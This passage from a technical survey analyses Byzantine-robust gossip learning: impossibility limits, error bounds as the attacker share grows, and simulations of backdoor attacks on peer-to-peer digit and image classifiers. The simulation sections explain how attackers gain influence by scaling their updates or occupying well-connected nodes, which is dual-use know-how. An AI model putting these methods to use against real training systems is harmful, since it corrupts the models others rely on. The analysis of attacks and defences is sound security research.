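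Now suppose that groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold x and y, while the Byzantine group 3 reports x to group 1 and y to group 2. Each honest group receives a matching model from one of the other two, so neither changes its own. The honest nodes never get closer to their mean, so the method is not robust. This is essentially the three-general argument with groups in place of generals.

Each honest node in this network has b = k Byzantine neighbours, and the honest subgraph has an algebraic connectivity of μ = 2k, so 2b = μ. With groups of ten and one link from each node to each of the other groups, b is 1 and μ is 2. Larger groups give each node more honest neighbours but leave b and μ unchanged. This is why the network fails even when Byzantine nodes are a tiny share of each honest node's neighbours. The honest nodes in each group have many links to one another but only a few to the other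 honest group.

The attack requires the Byzantine nodes to send different models to the two honest groups. The converse therefore doesn't apply to attackers who only poison their training data, like those in the simulations by Pham and colleagues.

### The limit when every node is linked to every other

In a complete graph, every node is linked to all the others. If each link has a weight of 1, every honest node has f Byzantine neighbours, so b = f. The n − f honest nodes also form a complete graph, whose algebraic connectivity is n − f. The condition becomes 2ρf < n − f, or f/n < 1/(2ρ + 1). *Adversarially Robust Distributed Optimization* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025), a set of slides on the same results, also gives the limit in this form.

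| Rule for adding up the differences | ρ | Byzantine share must be below | Largest f with n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with knowledge of which nodes are Byzantine | 1 | 1/3 | 33 |
| Clipping to the length of the 2b-th largest difference | 2 | 1/5 | 19 |
| Discarding the b largest differences | 4 | 1/9 | 11 |

With ρ = 1, the guarantee reaches one third, which is also where the converse shows robustness to be impossible. But a rule with ρ = 1 would need information about which nodes are Byzantine, and a node with that information could ignore them. Whether a practical rule can reach ρ = 1 is an open question. The best practical rule in the paper has ρ = 2 and a limit of one fifth.

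On a complete graph, a Byzantine share of 30% is below the point where robustness becomes impossible but well above what the practical clipping rule guarantees. With 30 Byzantine nodes among 100, μ is 70. The condition holds for ρ = 1, because 2b = 60 is below 70, but fails for ρ = 2, because 4b = 120 is above it. The 20% share that many studies use by default falls just outside the clipping rule's guarantee, which requires a share strictly below one fifth.

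Other practical rules have much lower limits. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* compares its result with that of an earlier method, for which the share of Byzantine nodes guaranteed to be tolerated shrinks as the network grows. In a complete graph with 100 honest nodes, that method's proof covers a share of only about 1%.

### The limit in a sparse random network

Most gossip networks are far from complete. Suppose that each node in a large random network has 20 neighbours and that 30% of the nodes are Byzantine. An average honest node then has six Byzantine neighbours and 14 honest ones. For a large random graph in which every node has d neighbours, a standard estimate of the algebraic connectivity is d − 2√(d − 1), which is about 6.8 for d = 14. Even with ρ = 1, the condition requires 2b to be below 6.8. Here b = 6, so 2b is 12 and the condition fails.

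The actual situation is worse, because b depends on the honest node with the most Byzantine neighbours. In a random network of 300 nodes, 210 of them honest, at least one honest node will probably have about 12 Byzantine neighbours, which makes 2b about 24. The same node has only about eight honest neighbours, and the algebraic connectivity cannot be much higher than the smallest number of honest neighbours any node has.

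If the attackers were spread perfectly evenly, the condition would allow four Byzantine neighbours out of 20 with ρ = 1, since 16 − 2√15 is about 8.25 and 2b is 8. With the practical rule, it would allow only two. If 30% of neighbours were Byzantine, each node would need about 280 neighbours to satisfy the condition, even with ρ = 1, so a guarantee of this type at 30% is realistic only in dense networks.

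The theorem gives no guarantee for a random network with 30% Byzantine nodes, but neither it nor its converse proves that an attack would succeed there. The converse shows that there is a network with the same b and μ on which every method fails, and its example is a network of three tight groups. A random network has no such groups for the attackers to exploit. Gaucher and his co-authors note that a proof based on other properties of the graph might allow more Byzantine nodes on particular networks.

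### When one Byzantine node is enough

Badly connected networks can fail at far lower shares. He et al. give an example with two groups of honest nodes, A and B. Each node is linked to all the others in its group, a single link joins the two groups, and one Byzantine node has a link to each group. Every honest node holds a 0 or a 1, and the honest nodes have to estimate the average.

In one case, all honest nodes in groups A and B hold 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to group A that it belongs to another large group, whose members all hold 1. In the other case, group A holds 0, group B holds 1, and the Byzantine node pretends to belong to a group that holds 0. Group A cannot tell the cases apart, because in both it appears to be linked to one group holding 0 and another holding 1. The correct average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so group A's estimate must be off by at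 least 0.25 in one of them. With 50 nodes in each group, the Byzantine share is 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

The condition 2b < μ also fails here. The Byzantine node gives b = 1, while the algebraic connectivity μ of two groups of 50 with one link between them is at most 0.04. So a share below one third does not make a network safe. He and colleagues even call the total share of Byzantine nodes irrelevant in the decentralised setting. Safety depends on how much weight those nodes' links have at honest nodes.

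Their own method, ClippedGossip, also shortens the differences between a node's model and its neighbours' models. Its guarantee uses the spectral gap γ, which measures how quickly plain averaging would bring the honest nodes together. γ is 1 if the honest nodes are all linked to one another and close to 0 if the network is barely connected. Let δ be the largest share of the averaging weight that Byzantine neighbours have at any honest node. One round multiplies the typical distance between the honest models and their mean by at most 1 − γ + c√δ, where c is a constant, so the honest nodes are guaranteed to move closer together only if c√δ < γ. The limit on δ is therefore proportional to γ², and halving γ reduces it to a quarter.

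For this reason, He and colleagues recommend adding random links. In one network of two groups, a single random link between the groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which would raise the permitted δ by a factor of about 3.4. They describe a network with γ = 0.35 and 10% attackers as one where their method provably works. That 10% is a third of the share that Pham and colleagues use.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* criticises this guarantee for allowing far fewer Byzantine nodes in large sparse networks than the condition based on ρ, and for requiring each node to choose its clipping length using information about which neighbours are honest. He and colleagues ran a version that estimates this length from the data, but no proof covers that version.

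### What happens when messages arrive late

Most of these proofs assume that nodes work in rounds and receive every message on time. In an asynchronous network, where messages can take any amount of time, an honest node cannot wait for all the others, because Byzantine nodes might never send anything. If 30 of 100 nodes are Byzantine, it can safely wait for only 70 messages. The missing 30 may all be from slow honest nodes, so up to 30 of the 70 received (43%) may be Byzantine. If 34 nodes are Byzantine, it can wait for only 66 messages, and a majority of them, 34, may be Byzantine. Delays alone therefore lower the limit on Byzantine nodes from one half to one third if most of the received messages must be honest.

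In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) prove that asynchronous learning without a server is equivalent to a problem they call averaging agreement, and they present two solutions. The first averages a set of vectors that lie close together. It needs n ≥ 6f + 1, so it withstands at most 16 Byzantine nodes among 100, but in return its result is about as close to the honest average as any method can guarantee. The second needs only n ≥ 3f + 1, so it withstands up to 33 among 100, which is the highest limit possible. It combines a trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a procedure in which nodes repeat messages to one another so that a sender cannot give different versions to different nodes.

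A share of 30% therefore exceeds the limit of one of these methods but not the other. The method that tolerates this share works in asynchronous networks but needs many extra messages. Both results also assume that every node can communicate with every other.

For sparse networks, *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* considers a milder form of delay. Nodes still work in rounds, but each one updates its model once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. This doubles ρ in the guarantee. On a complete graph, the limit on the Byzantine share for the practical clipping rule falls from one fifth to one ninth, though a more careful calculation in the same paper gives about 13%.

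None of these results covers the basic gossip learning that Pham and colleagues simulate. In that method, a node merges each incoming model with its own immediately, so it never has several neighbours' models to compare.

### Testing received models on a node's own data

All the impossibility arguments in this section rely on an honest node receiving the same information in two different situations. The node can use its own data to tell them apart. In the network of three groups, a node in group 1 that receives the models x and y could test both on its own examples and keep whichever makes fewer mistakes. Guo and colleagues propose a similar defence, in which nodes keep only the received models that perform well on local samples.

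In principle, such a test works with any share of Byzantine neighbours. One good model among 20 is enough, because the node judges each model by its performance and does not need a majority. If all 20 fail, the node can continue training alone. This does not contradict the proofs, which concern nodes that must approximate the average of the honest models from messages alone, whereas a node that tests models is looking for one that works well on its own data.

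The test requires the node's data to resemble that of its honest neighbours. He and colleagues state that the method of Guo and colleagues only works when all nodes draw their data from the same distribution. For example, if a node has only images of the digits 0 to 4 and its honest neighbour has only the digits 5 to 9, the neighbour's model may never have been trained on a 0. It will probably fail the test, even though it has learned the digits that the node lacks. If the node rejects such models, it is safe from attackers but gains nothing from the network.

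The node also needs enough data to measure performance reliably. If a node in the simulations by Pham and colleagues used all 250 of its images for testing, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would usually score between 86% and 94%. An attacker who lowered accuracy by one or two points would be hard to detect in a single test. The node would also have to keep the test images out of its training data, or the results would favour its own model.

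Finally, the test detects only harm that shows up on the node's own examples. A backdoor is designed to avoid this, and a model with one would pass because honest nodes have no images with the attacker's mark. Testing on local data can therefore tolerate more Byzantine nodes than the limits allow when attacks are untargeted and cause large losses of accuracy, but it offers little protection against the backdoor that Pham and colleagues studied.

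## Proofs of how damage grows below the limit

Below the limit on the Byzantine share, proofs can bound the error that attackers cause. Going from 10% to 20% Byzantine nodes doubles some of these bounds and multiplies others by more than five. How fast a bound grows depends on what the attackers can send, how much the honest nodes' data differ and how unevenly the attackers are spread through the network.

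### Plain averaging

Suppose the honest data alone would train a parameter to 0 and the attackers' data alone would train it to 10. If every node's loss has the same curvature, plain averaging settles at 1 with 10% attackers, 2 with 20% and 3 with 30%. More generally, if f of the n nodes are attackers and every poisoned gradient lies within a distance A of the average honest gradient, the average over all n nodes lies within (f/n)A of the honest average. Twice as many attackers among the same n nodes can therefore shift the average twice as far.

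Near the best model, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it, so shifts of 1, 2 and 3 raise the loss by about 1, 4 and 9 units. Many proofs bound a squared quantity, usually the squared length of the average honest gradient, which is zero at the best model. When such a bound doubles, the limit on the gradient's length grows only about 1.4 times.

Attackers who send manipulated parameters can make A as large as they like, so a single attacker can do unlimited damage to a plain average. Adding more attackers does not increase the possible damage.

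Attackers who keep their values moderate to avoid detection give up this advantage, and the proportional bound applies to them again. They can still do considerable harm. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that flipping the labels on 5% of the machines reduced the accuracy of a model trained with plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%.

### Robust rules when nodes hold similar data

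Yin and colleagues also prove how the error grows under the median and the trimmed mean. They assume that a server combines the gradients and that all examples come from the same distribution. If each node has m examples, the distance between the trained model and the best one is of the order of

(1/√m) · (f/n + 1/√n),

ignoring constants and logarithms. (The median adds a term that shrinks as 1/m.) The 1/√n part is ordinary sampling error, which remains without attackers. The attackers' part is proportional to their share. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve a better rate on every problem of this kind.

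With 100 nodes, the bracket is 0.1 without attackers and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with 10, 20 and 30 attackers. If the two parts have similar constants, doubling the attackers from 10 to 20 raises the total error by only half. Under this formula, the share of attackers also appears to matter more than their number, since the bracket is 0.40 for 30 attackers among 100 nodes and 0.38 for 45 among 150.

To see how attackers add to the error, suppose that the honest values for one parameter follow a bell curve and that all attackers send huge values. The median of 100 values lies next to the 50th smallest. With 10 attackers, that is the 50th of 90 honest values, about 0.14 standard deviations above the honest average. With 20 attackers it is the 50th of 80, at 0.32 standard deviations, and with 30 it is the 50th of 70, at 0.57. With 40, the error reaches 0.97. The error is nearly proportional to the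 share of attackers at first, because many honest values lie close to the middle. It then grows faster as the median moves into the tail of the curve, where honest values are sparser.

The constant in the trimmed mean's guarantee has a similar effect. If the rule removes a share of values from each end equal to the attackers' share, f/n, the attackers' part of the bound is proportional to (f/n)/(1/2 − f/n). This ratio is 0.25 at a share of 10%, 0.67 at 20% and 1.5 at 30%, so this part of the bound is close to proportional to the attackers' share only when that share is well below one half.

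### Robust rules when nodes hold different data

Differences between honest nodes' data also raise the error below the limit. *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that, with a server, the squared length of the average honest gradient can be forced to at least

(1/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²,

where G and B are the constants that limit how far apart the honest gradients may lie.

For B = 0, an example with 100 nodes gives the same result. Ten nodes send the gradient 3.18 and the other 90 send 0. If the ten are honest and ten of the others are Byzantine, the honest average is 10 × 3.18/90, or about 0.35. The average squared distance of the honest gradients from it is 1, which G = 1 permits. If the ten are Byzantine instead, the honest average is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so its estimate must be wrong by at least 0.18 in one of them. The square of that error is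 0.031, which matches the formula.

A positive B reduces the denominator by a further B²f, so the error rises faster as f grows. The table gives f/(n − (2 + B²)f) without the factor G²/4.

| Byzantine share | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 3.0 |

Raising the share of attackers from 10% to 30% multiplies the error by 6 if B = 0 and by 21 if B = 1. A few extra attackers have a large effect close to the limit. With B = 1 and 100 nodes, the value rises from 3 with 30 attackers to 8 with 32 attackers and 33 with 33 attackers.

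These are lower bounds, but the paper's upper bound has the same form. The best possible aggregation rule would guarantee an error of at most four times the lower bound. Known rules come within a constant factor of that ideal, although their guarantees fail at a lower share of Byzantine nodes. The upper bound can be too loose to be useful. In a regression test with more than a quarter of the nodes Byzantine, it exceeded the loss of the untrained model.

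At low shares, the squared error in this formula is proportional to f/n, so the error grows with the square root of the share, and four times as many attackers do twice as much damage. The first few attackers do more damage than they would if the nodes held similar data. With similar data, honest gradients far from the average are rare, and attackers cannot safely imitate them. The condition with G limits only the average squared distance, so a small group of honest nodes may lie very far from the average, and attackers can pose as such a group.

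Byzantine nodes may also slow training. In the guarantee for gradient descent, the number of rounds needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κB²), where κ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. For B = 1 and the best possible κ, this factor is 1.1 when 10% of nodes are Byzantine, 1.5 at 20% and 4 at 30%. It is not known whether any algorithm could avoid the slowdown.

### Poisoned data and arbitrary messages

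Most of these results allow attackers to send anything. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) compares such attackers with ones who only poison their data, again in a system with a server. It studies stability, which is how much the model's loss on any example can change when one of an honest node's training examples changes. An unstable method may perform much worse on new data than on its training data.

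For convex losses and an aggregation rule called SMEA, data poisoning provably worsens stability by an amount of the order of f/(n − f), where f of the n nodes are Byzantine. This is 0.11 at a share of 10%, 0.25 at 20% and 0.43 at 30%, so it grows slightly faster than the share. For Byzantine nodes that can send anything, the upper bound is of the order of √(f/(n − f)), which is 0.33, 0.50 and 0.65 at the same shares. Between 10% and 30%, the first expression roughly quadruples and the second roughly doubles. Both leave out constant factors, so these growth rates are more informative than the gap between the two sets of values.

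A matching lower bound for arbitrary messages exists only when attackers make up at least one third of the nodes. SMEA averages the n − f gradients that agree best with one another. In the proof, the honest nodes form two equal groups with opposite gradients, and the attackers try to make SMEA discard one group entirely. With 34 attackers among 100 nodes, each honest group has 33 members and SMEA averages 66 gradients, so it can choose 34 false ones and 32 from a single honest group. With 30 attackers, each honest group has 35 members and SMEA averages 70 gradients. Even if it includes all 30 false ones, it needs 40 honest ones, so at least five must come from the second group.

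The attackers in the proof also watch the honest gradients and change their behaviour when they detect the altered example. Nodes that poison their data before training starts cannot do this.

### Repeated rounds of gossip

Without a server, Byzantine nodes can send different values to different neighbours and keep the honest models apart. The honest nodes then need several rounds of averaging to agree, and the attackers can add some bias in each round.

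*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* bounds the total. Let q = 2ρb/μ, so that q = 1 is the limit of the paper's guarantee. As before, ρ rates the aggregation rule, b is the largest weight of Byzantine neighbours at any honest node, and μ is the honest subgraph's algebraic connectivity. Let γ be μ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the same Laplacian matrix. It is 1 for a complete graph and close to 0 for a poorly connected one. After any number of rounds, the squared distance between the honest nodes' average and its starting point is at most

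4q/(γ(1 − q)²)

times the initial variance, which is the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean.

On a complete graph of 100 nodes, γ = 1. If ρ = 1, which no practical rule is known to achieve, then q = 2f/(n − f). The table also includes a tighter bound that the paper gives just before this simpler one.

| Byzantine nodes | q | Bias bound after one round | Simple bound for many rounds | Tighter bound for many rounds |
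|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 168 | 156 |

All the bounds are multiples of the initial variance. After one round, the bound with 30 attackers is only about four times as large as with 10, but over many rounds it is more than a hundred times as large. The variance may shrink by a factor of only q per round, and the bias that attackers can add depends on the variance that remains. The variance is guaranteed to fall below 1% of its initial value after 4 rounds with 10 attackers, 7 with 20 and 30 with 30. Near the limit, the honest nodes stay apart for longer, which gives the attackers more opportunities to add bias.

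With the practical clipping rule (ρ = 2), the simple bound is 5.8 at 10 attackers, and there is no finite bound at 20. Sparse networks also have a smaller γ. In a large random network where each honest node has 14 honest neighbours, γ is about 0.32, and the simple bound at q = 0.5 is 25 instead of 8.

These figures are upper bounds and may be very loose, so the paper does not show that 30 attackers can move the honest average by anywhere near 168 times the variance. The bounds also leave out the training steps between rounds.

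### How chance concentrates attackers

If each node has 20 neighbours drawn at random from a large network, the binomial distribution gives the following probabilities for an honest node.

| Byzantine share of the network | At least 7 of 20 neighbours Byzantine | At least 10 of 20 neighbours Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 39% | 5% |

When the Byzantine share is 10%, about 2.4 of every 1,000 honest nodes would have seven or more Byzantine neighbours. The number rises to 87 at 20% and 392 at 30%. Doubling the share from 10% to 20% therefore multiplies the number of such nodes by 36.

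An uneven spread of attackers does not always increase the average damage. If the damage to each node is proportional to its number of Byzantine neighbours, nodes with more of them than average offset nodes with fewer, and the average damage stays proportional to the Byzantine share of the network. Robust rules behave differently. Suppose one limits the damage well with up to six Byzantine neighbours but fails with seven. As the number of attackers grows, the share of honest nodes where the rule fails rises from 0.2% to 9% and then to 39%, so damage grows much faster than the number of attackers.

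The same rule would fail more suddenly in a dense network. With 200 neighbours per node and a 30% Byzantine share, about 7% of honest nodes have at least 35% Byzantine neighbours, compared with 39% when each node has 20 neighbours. In the dense network, fewer than one honest node in a hundred million has neighbours that are at least half Byzantine. Sparse networks start to fail at lower shares because a few nodes exceed the limit by chance.

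When peers change every round, an honest node has many more chances to draw an unusually high share of attackers. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, study a method in which each honest node requests models from a few random peers per round. Their "effective adversarial fraction" is the largest Byzantine share that any honest node is likely to face during training, counting the node's own model among those it combines. With 100 nodes, 10 attackers, 15 peers per round and 200 rounds, this fraction is 7 out of 16, or 44%. They report that with more than 10 attackers it exceeds one half and robust rules fail.

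In this set-up, the expected number of bad draws, in which attackers supply at least half of a node's 16 models, rises from about 0.03 with 10 attackers to 31 with 20 and 550 with 30. Training may survive a single bad draw among thousands, but hundreds are harder to withstand. The guaranteed error also depends on the effective fraction, which is 44% here even though only 10% of the network is Byzantine.

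Giving each node more peers solves much of this problem. El Mrini and colleagues calculate that in a network of 100,000 nodes with 10% attackers, 30 peers are enough to keep an honest majority at every honest node for 200 rounds. By a similar calculation, a 30% share would require nearly 200 peers. Both figures assume that nodes choose whom to request models from. If nodes instead accept whatever others send, attackers can send more often and increase their share of the messages.

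An overwhelmed node can also pass bad models on to its neighbours. He and colleagues tested this on a ring of five honest nodes with similar data, each with two Byzantine neighbours. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. Adding one more Byzantine neighbour to a single honest node, which left it without an honest majority, always ruined training for the entire ring under these two methods, but not under the team's own clipping method.

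A simple model shows how such spreading can cause a sudden collapse. Each node listens to 20 others drawn at random, and an honest node becomes permanently corrupted once at least ten of those 20 are corrupted. About 0.3% of the honest nodes eventually become corrupted when 20% of nodes start out Byzantine, and about 2% when 25% do. At 30%, each newly corrupted group is large enough to corrupt a larger one, and the whole network fails within a few rounds. The tipping point is between 26% and 27%. The model is pessimistic, because honest nodes in a real network keep training on their own data and may recover.

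### When a plain average beats a robust rule

Robust rules can also do worse than a plain average. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses decentralised gradient descent when some nodes have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol. The paper compares robust rules with a weighted mean whose weights sum to one over the models each node receives and also over those it sends.

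Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest node's gradient and the honest average. For the weighted mean, the squared gradient is of the order of (f/n)²ξ² on any connected network. For the best robust rules in a broad class that includes the trimmed mean, it is of the order of d²ξ², where d is the largest Byzantine share among the models that any honest node combines, including its own. If the attackers are unevenly spread, d exceeds the overall Byzantine share f/n, and the weighted mean can have the smaller error.

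One of their networks is a fan of ten nodes, in which a poisoned centre node is connected to each of nine honest nodes in a line. Poisoned nodes therefore make up 10% of the network. Each node at the end of the line combines its own model with one honest and one poisoned model, so d is one third. If the constants were equal, the robust rule's squared error would be about 11 times that of the weighted mean. In another network, d is one ninth and the same ratio is 1.2.

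A robust rule discards or limits unusual models, and when every node holds different data, honest models are unusual too. The weighted mean keeps their information. It also benefits because poisoned nodes still pass on what they receive from others. Peng and colleagues tested a line of nodes in which a poisoned node separates two groups of honest nodes. When each node held different classes, several robust rules lost much of their accuracy, while the weighted mean did best.

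The result depends on several conditions:

- The poisoned gradients must stay within a bounded distance A of the honest average. This holds for false labels in the simple classifier that the proof uses as an example, but not for nodes that can send any parameters.
- A must be of the same order as ξ, which requires very different data across honest nodes.
- The proof covers training with full gradients, whereas the larger experiments use random batches.

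The advantage disappears when every node has similar data. In experiments with such data, all methods did well on two of the networks, and some robust rules beat the weighted mean on the fan. Pham and colleagues also gave their nodes similar data, so their simulations do not meet the second condition. But the upper bound for the weighted mean does not need that condition, and it fits the small loss of accuracy they saw on clean digits. The bound does not cover a backdoor's success, which can rise while the gradient on clean data stays close to zero.

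### Proportional growth, steepening and thresholds

The table compares how quantities from these proofs and calculations grow, with the value at a 10% share set to 1.

| Quantity | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of a plain average under bounded data poisoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Squared error with a server, B = 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 6 |
| Squared error with a server, B = 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 21 |
| Squared bias bound for repeated gossip, complete graph, ρ = 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 114 |
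| Share of honest nodes with at least 10 Byzantine neighbours out of 20 | 1 | about 360 | about 6,700 |

Damage grows in proportion to the number of attackers when each has limited influence and nothing filters their contributions. It grows increasingly fast as their share approaches a limit when attackers can send anything and a robust rule has to distinguish them from honest nodes. The growth resembles a threshold when the rule at each node works up to a certain share of attackers among its neighbours and then fails, especially if failed nodes corrupt others.

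Squaring exaggerates some of the differences. The square roots of the values for B = 0 are 1, 1.6 and 2.4, so the unsquared error grows more slowly than the share over this range. For repeated gossip the square roots are 1, 2.3 and 10.7, which still grow much faster than the share. None of these quantities is a loss of accuracy in percentage points, which cannot exceed 100 and so must eventually level off.

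A share of 30% has no special meaning if damage is proportional to the number of attackers. With a server and B = 1, it is just below the limit of one third, where adding a few attackers multiplies the error. In the simple model of spreading corruption, it is just above the tipping point, and removing a seventh of the attackers would protect almost every honest node.

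## Simulations on peer-to-peer networks

In simulated networks without a server, attackers controlling 30% of the nodes have sometimes done little harm, while attackers controlling 5% or less have sometimes done a great deal. The outcome depended mainly on what the attackers could send, where they were in the network and whether they could influence which nodes became neighbours. Few experiments change only the number of attackers, so the results show only roughly how damage grows with that number.

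### A backdoor at a 30% share with no defence

Pham and colleagues tested their backdoor on a gossip-learning algorithm. To reduce traffic, the algorithm splits the model's parameters into S parts, sends one part per message, and uses tokens to control how often nodes send. The model is a logistic regression, which scores each of the ten digits by a weighted sum of an image's 784 pixels. It has about 7,850 parameters, so a message contains all of them at S = 1 and about 260 at S = 30. The algorithm does not filter or limit what a node receives.

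The simulations cover five kinds of network, each with 100 or 150 nodes.

| Network | How nodes are linked |
|---|---|
| 20 fan-out | Each node can send to 20 others |
| Random 20-regular | Each node has 20 two-way links |
| Watts–Strogatz | Each node starts with 20 links to nearby nodes, and each link has a 50% chance of being moved to a random node |
| Erdős–Rényi | Every pair has the same chance of a link, which gives about nine or ten neighbours per node |
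| Zipf | A few nodes have very many neighbours, and most have one or two |

The mild results described earlier, little loss of clean accuracy and a backdoor success rate of 10% to 20%, come from the first four networks, where every node was online and the 30% that were Byzantine were placed at random. The 20 fan-out network was the most vulnerable and the Watts–Strogatz network the least.

These mild results hold only when the algorithm splits the model into many parts (a large S). At S = 1, and sometimes at S = 4, honest nodes became much worse at classifying clean digits and much more likely to classify marked digits as the attacker intended. Pham and colleagues suggest that splitting dilutes the attack. The nine marked pixels have 90 weights, one per pixel and digit, and a message carries all of them at S = 1 but about three on average at S = 30. This explanation is plausible but incomplete,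 because splitting dilutes the honest parameters in the same way.

Honest training may do little to remove the backdoor. In logistic regression, an image changes a pixel's weights in proportion to that pixel's value, so an image in which the pattern's nine pixels are blank does not change their weights. If digits rarely cover those pixels, honest nodes weaken the backdoor mostly by merging their models with one another. This would also explain how a model can stay accurate on clean digits while it learns the backdoor.

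In another set of runs, each node had only a 20% chance of being online in any round. Training took longer, but the final results were close to those with every node online. The exception was S = 1, where honest nodes started badly but ended up more accurate and less affected by the backdoor than when all nodes were always online. The attackers were also offline most of the time, which probably weakened them.

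### Attackers in the best-connected positions

Pham and colleagues then compared random placement with a strategy that makes the nodes with the most neighbours Byzantine. Both cases had 45 attackers (30%) among 150 nodes, all online. On the Zipf network, choosing the best-connected nodes lowered clean accuracy by a further 38% and raised the backdoor's success rate by a further 48%, apparently in percentage points.

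On the Watts–Strogatz network, the placement made little difference. The paper's results section gives a 6% drop in clean accuracy and a 1% rise in the backdoor's success rate, but its conclusion swaps the two numbers. Both effects are much smaller than those on the Zipf network.

The local share explains most of this contrast. In a Zipf network of this type, the chance that a node has k neighbours is proportional to 1/k², so about 61% of nodes have one neighbour, 15% have two and 24% have three or more. In a network of 150, roughly 36 nodes have three or more neighbours, so 45 attackers can occupy all of these and some of the nodes with two. Every honest node then has only one or two neighbours, and at least three quarters of the links from honest nodes lead to attackers. With random placement, the average would be about 30%. On the Watts–Strogatz network, nodes have similar numbers of neighbours,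 so the attackers gain little by choosing which nodes to occupy.

The damage to clean accuracy is a disadvantage for the attackers, because a backdoor works best when nobody notices it. If a node's model suddenly can't classify ordinary digits, that is a reason to distrust the node's neighbours.

### The only sweep over the number of attackers

Pham and colleagues varied the number of Byzantine nodes in one set-up, a Zipf network of 150 nodes with S = 8 and nodes online 20% of the time. Five attackers, or 3% of the network, had almost no effect, even in the best-connected positions. Any given number of attackers did more harm in those positions than when placed at random. But 40 attackers placed at random raised the backdoor's success rate about 5% more than 20 in the best-connected positions.

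Forty attackers placed at random did about 5% more harm than 20 in the best positions. Forty in the best positions did even more, so doubling the attackers there increased the harm by more than about 5%. Doubling the attackers placed at random also increased it by more than about 5%, because 20 at random did less harm than 20 in the best positions. These comparisons do not show whether the harm doubled.

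The 40 random attackers did more damage than the 20 well-connected ones. This is surprising because, by the 1/k² rule, the 20 best-connected nodes hold about 63% of all link ends, while 40 random nodes hold about 27% on average. One likely reason is that a node in gossip learning does not send more messages just because it has more neighbours. The 40 attackers also trained on 2,000 poisoned images, compared with 1,000 for the 20. A well-connected attacker that follows the protocol also receives many honest models, merges them with its own poisoned model and passes the mixture on.

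The sweep provides little evidence about other networks. It tests only the type of network in which placement matters most, and only one value of S. It includes no defence, so it cannot show what share of attackers would defeat one.

The runs with 100 and 150 nodes both keep the share of attackers at 30%, so they can't show whether a higher share does more harm when the number of attackers stays the same. Testing this would require comparing, for example, 30 attackers among 100 nodes with 30 among 150. The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of the share either, because it changes the number of attackers and their share together.

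### How 5% of nodes can plant a backdoor

In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) obtained much stronger backdoors with far fewer attackers. In their standard test, three of 60 nodes were Byzantine. Each node held 5,200 images of handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection, and honest nodes averaged the updates they received. Within 200 rounds, the attackers made honest nodes misclassify about 99% of marked images, while accuracy on clean images reached 95% or more.

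The attackers had several advantages over those in Pham and colleagues' simulations. They marked half of their images instead of a fifth, trained on them for longer and multiplied their updates by ten before sending them. The scaling makes this a model-poisoning attack. In a plain average, three attackers with updates ten times as large have about as much influence as 30 ordinary ones. With 57 honest nodes in the network, that is about 34% of the total influence, although the attackers make up only 5% of the nodes.

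The same arithmetic applies to a single honest node. Suppose it has 12 neighbours, the average in the standard network, and one is Byzantine. If all updates start out equally large, the attacker supplies 10 of the 22 units, counting the node's own update. The attacker makes up 8% of the node's neighbours but has 45% of the influence on its result.

Syros and colleagues also tested 1 to 6 attackers among 60 nodes and found that the backdoor succeeded more often with more attackers. They compared the models at fixed levels of clean accuracy, from 80% to 96%, so the results show how far the backdoor had spread at a given stage of training. By the end, three attackers had reached almost complete success, so doubling their number could speed up the attack but hardly increase its final success rate.

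When models had reached an accuracy of 90% to 93%, attackers chosen for their central positions were generally about twice as successful as randomly placed ones. At 97% accuracy, both kinds succeeded. Attackers who could see only 20% of the nodes when choosing their positions still reached a success rate of 98%.

Networks with a few highly connected hubs were the most vulnerable of the three main types, as in the Zipf results. Differences between the nodes' data also helped the attackers. When a few nodes held most examples of a digit, fewer honest nodes could correct the errors that attackers introduced about it.

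In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, a single attacker among 30 nodes planted a working backdoor without enlarging its updates. The paper rounds the attacker's share of the nodes to 5%, but it is 3.3%. The attacker marked only 0.5% of its images, or about eight if the nodes split the training set equally. Such a strong result needs independent replication, but it suggests that the type of model matters a great deal. In logistic regression, nine marked pixels have to outweigh the rest of the image in a simple sum. The network used for CIFAR-10 has about 550,000 parameters and can learn to detect the mark as a separate feature.

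### What the defences against this backdoor achieved

Syros and colleagues tested defences with six attackers among 60 nodes. A trimmed mean that removes one value at each end had no effect on the backdoor's final success rate, which still reached 100%. This is not surprising, because an honest node in that network has more than one Byzantine neighbour on average. Limiting the length of every update to 0.25 reduced the success rate to 40%, but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. Looser limits did not stop the backdoor.

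Their own defence limits the size of each update a node uses, to 1 for its own and 0.1 for each neighbour's. After 200 rounds, the backdoor's success rate was zero and clean accuracy was 96%. If a node has 12 neighbours and every update reaches its limit, one attacker supplies 0.1 of a total of 2.2, or less than 5%. An attacker can't gain more influence by enlarging its update past the limit, so influence is again roughly proportional to the number of Byzantine neighbours.

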